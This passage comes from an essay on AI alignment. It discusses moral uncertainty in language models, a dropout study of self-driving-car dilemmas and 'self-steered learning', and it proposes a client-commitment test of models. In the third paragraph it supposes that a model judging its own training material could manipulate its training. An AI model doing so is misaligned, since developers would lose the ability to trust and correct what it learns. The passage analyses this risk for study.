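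Uncertainty in a model's answers isn't the same as credence in moral theories either. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) gave 32 open models thousands of dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They measured confidence by how unevenly a model divided its probability between the two answers. Confidence depended more on the model than on the kind of dilemma. They then randomly switched off a tenth of the models' attention weights while the models answered, and compared the models' average preferences with those of people in a large survey. By a count of their results, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human preferences, seven moved further away and one didn't move. The distance for Llama-3.1-70B, which started as one of the closest, fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

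Kwon and colleagues take this as a case for making models less confident about moral questions. But their own breakdown shows that the average uncertainty within a given scenario hardly changed, while the answers came to depend more on the scenario. So the models may have improved because they responded more to the details, not because they became less certain.

Of the two faults, self-steered learning is closer to current practice. It requires only a system that pursues a goal while its own actions help determine that goal, even if the system has no nosy values and does not choose updatelessly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a milder, related case, in which a language model learns from moral arguments it has judged itself. The training made the model's decisions more consistent but did not improve its moral judgment correspondingly. The study did not catch a model manipulating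 its training, but a model that judges its own training material has a clear opportunity to do so. Most systems have less opportunity because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, developers usually learn the reward function at one stage and optimise for it at another. The risk grows if systems keep learning what people want while working for them.

The puzzle about nosy values would matter more for systems that kept explicit probabilities over what people value and chose whole policies in advance, or that could rewrite the rule by which they learn. Even then, a builder would need to know how far people's values extend to worlds where those values are not the true ones, and none of these experiments set out to measure that in people or in models. A simple test would be to tell a model that it is about to work for one of two clients with opposed wishes, and have it commit to instructions for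 each case before it learns which client is real. If it wrote the same instructions for both, and kept to them after meeting the client whose wishes they failed to meet, it would be behaving like the machine that makes rainbows everywhere.
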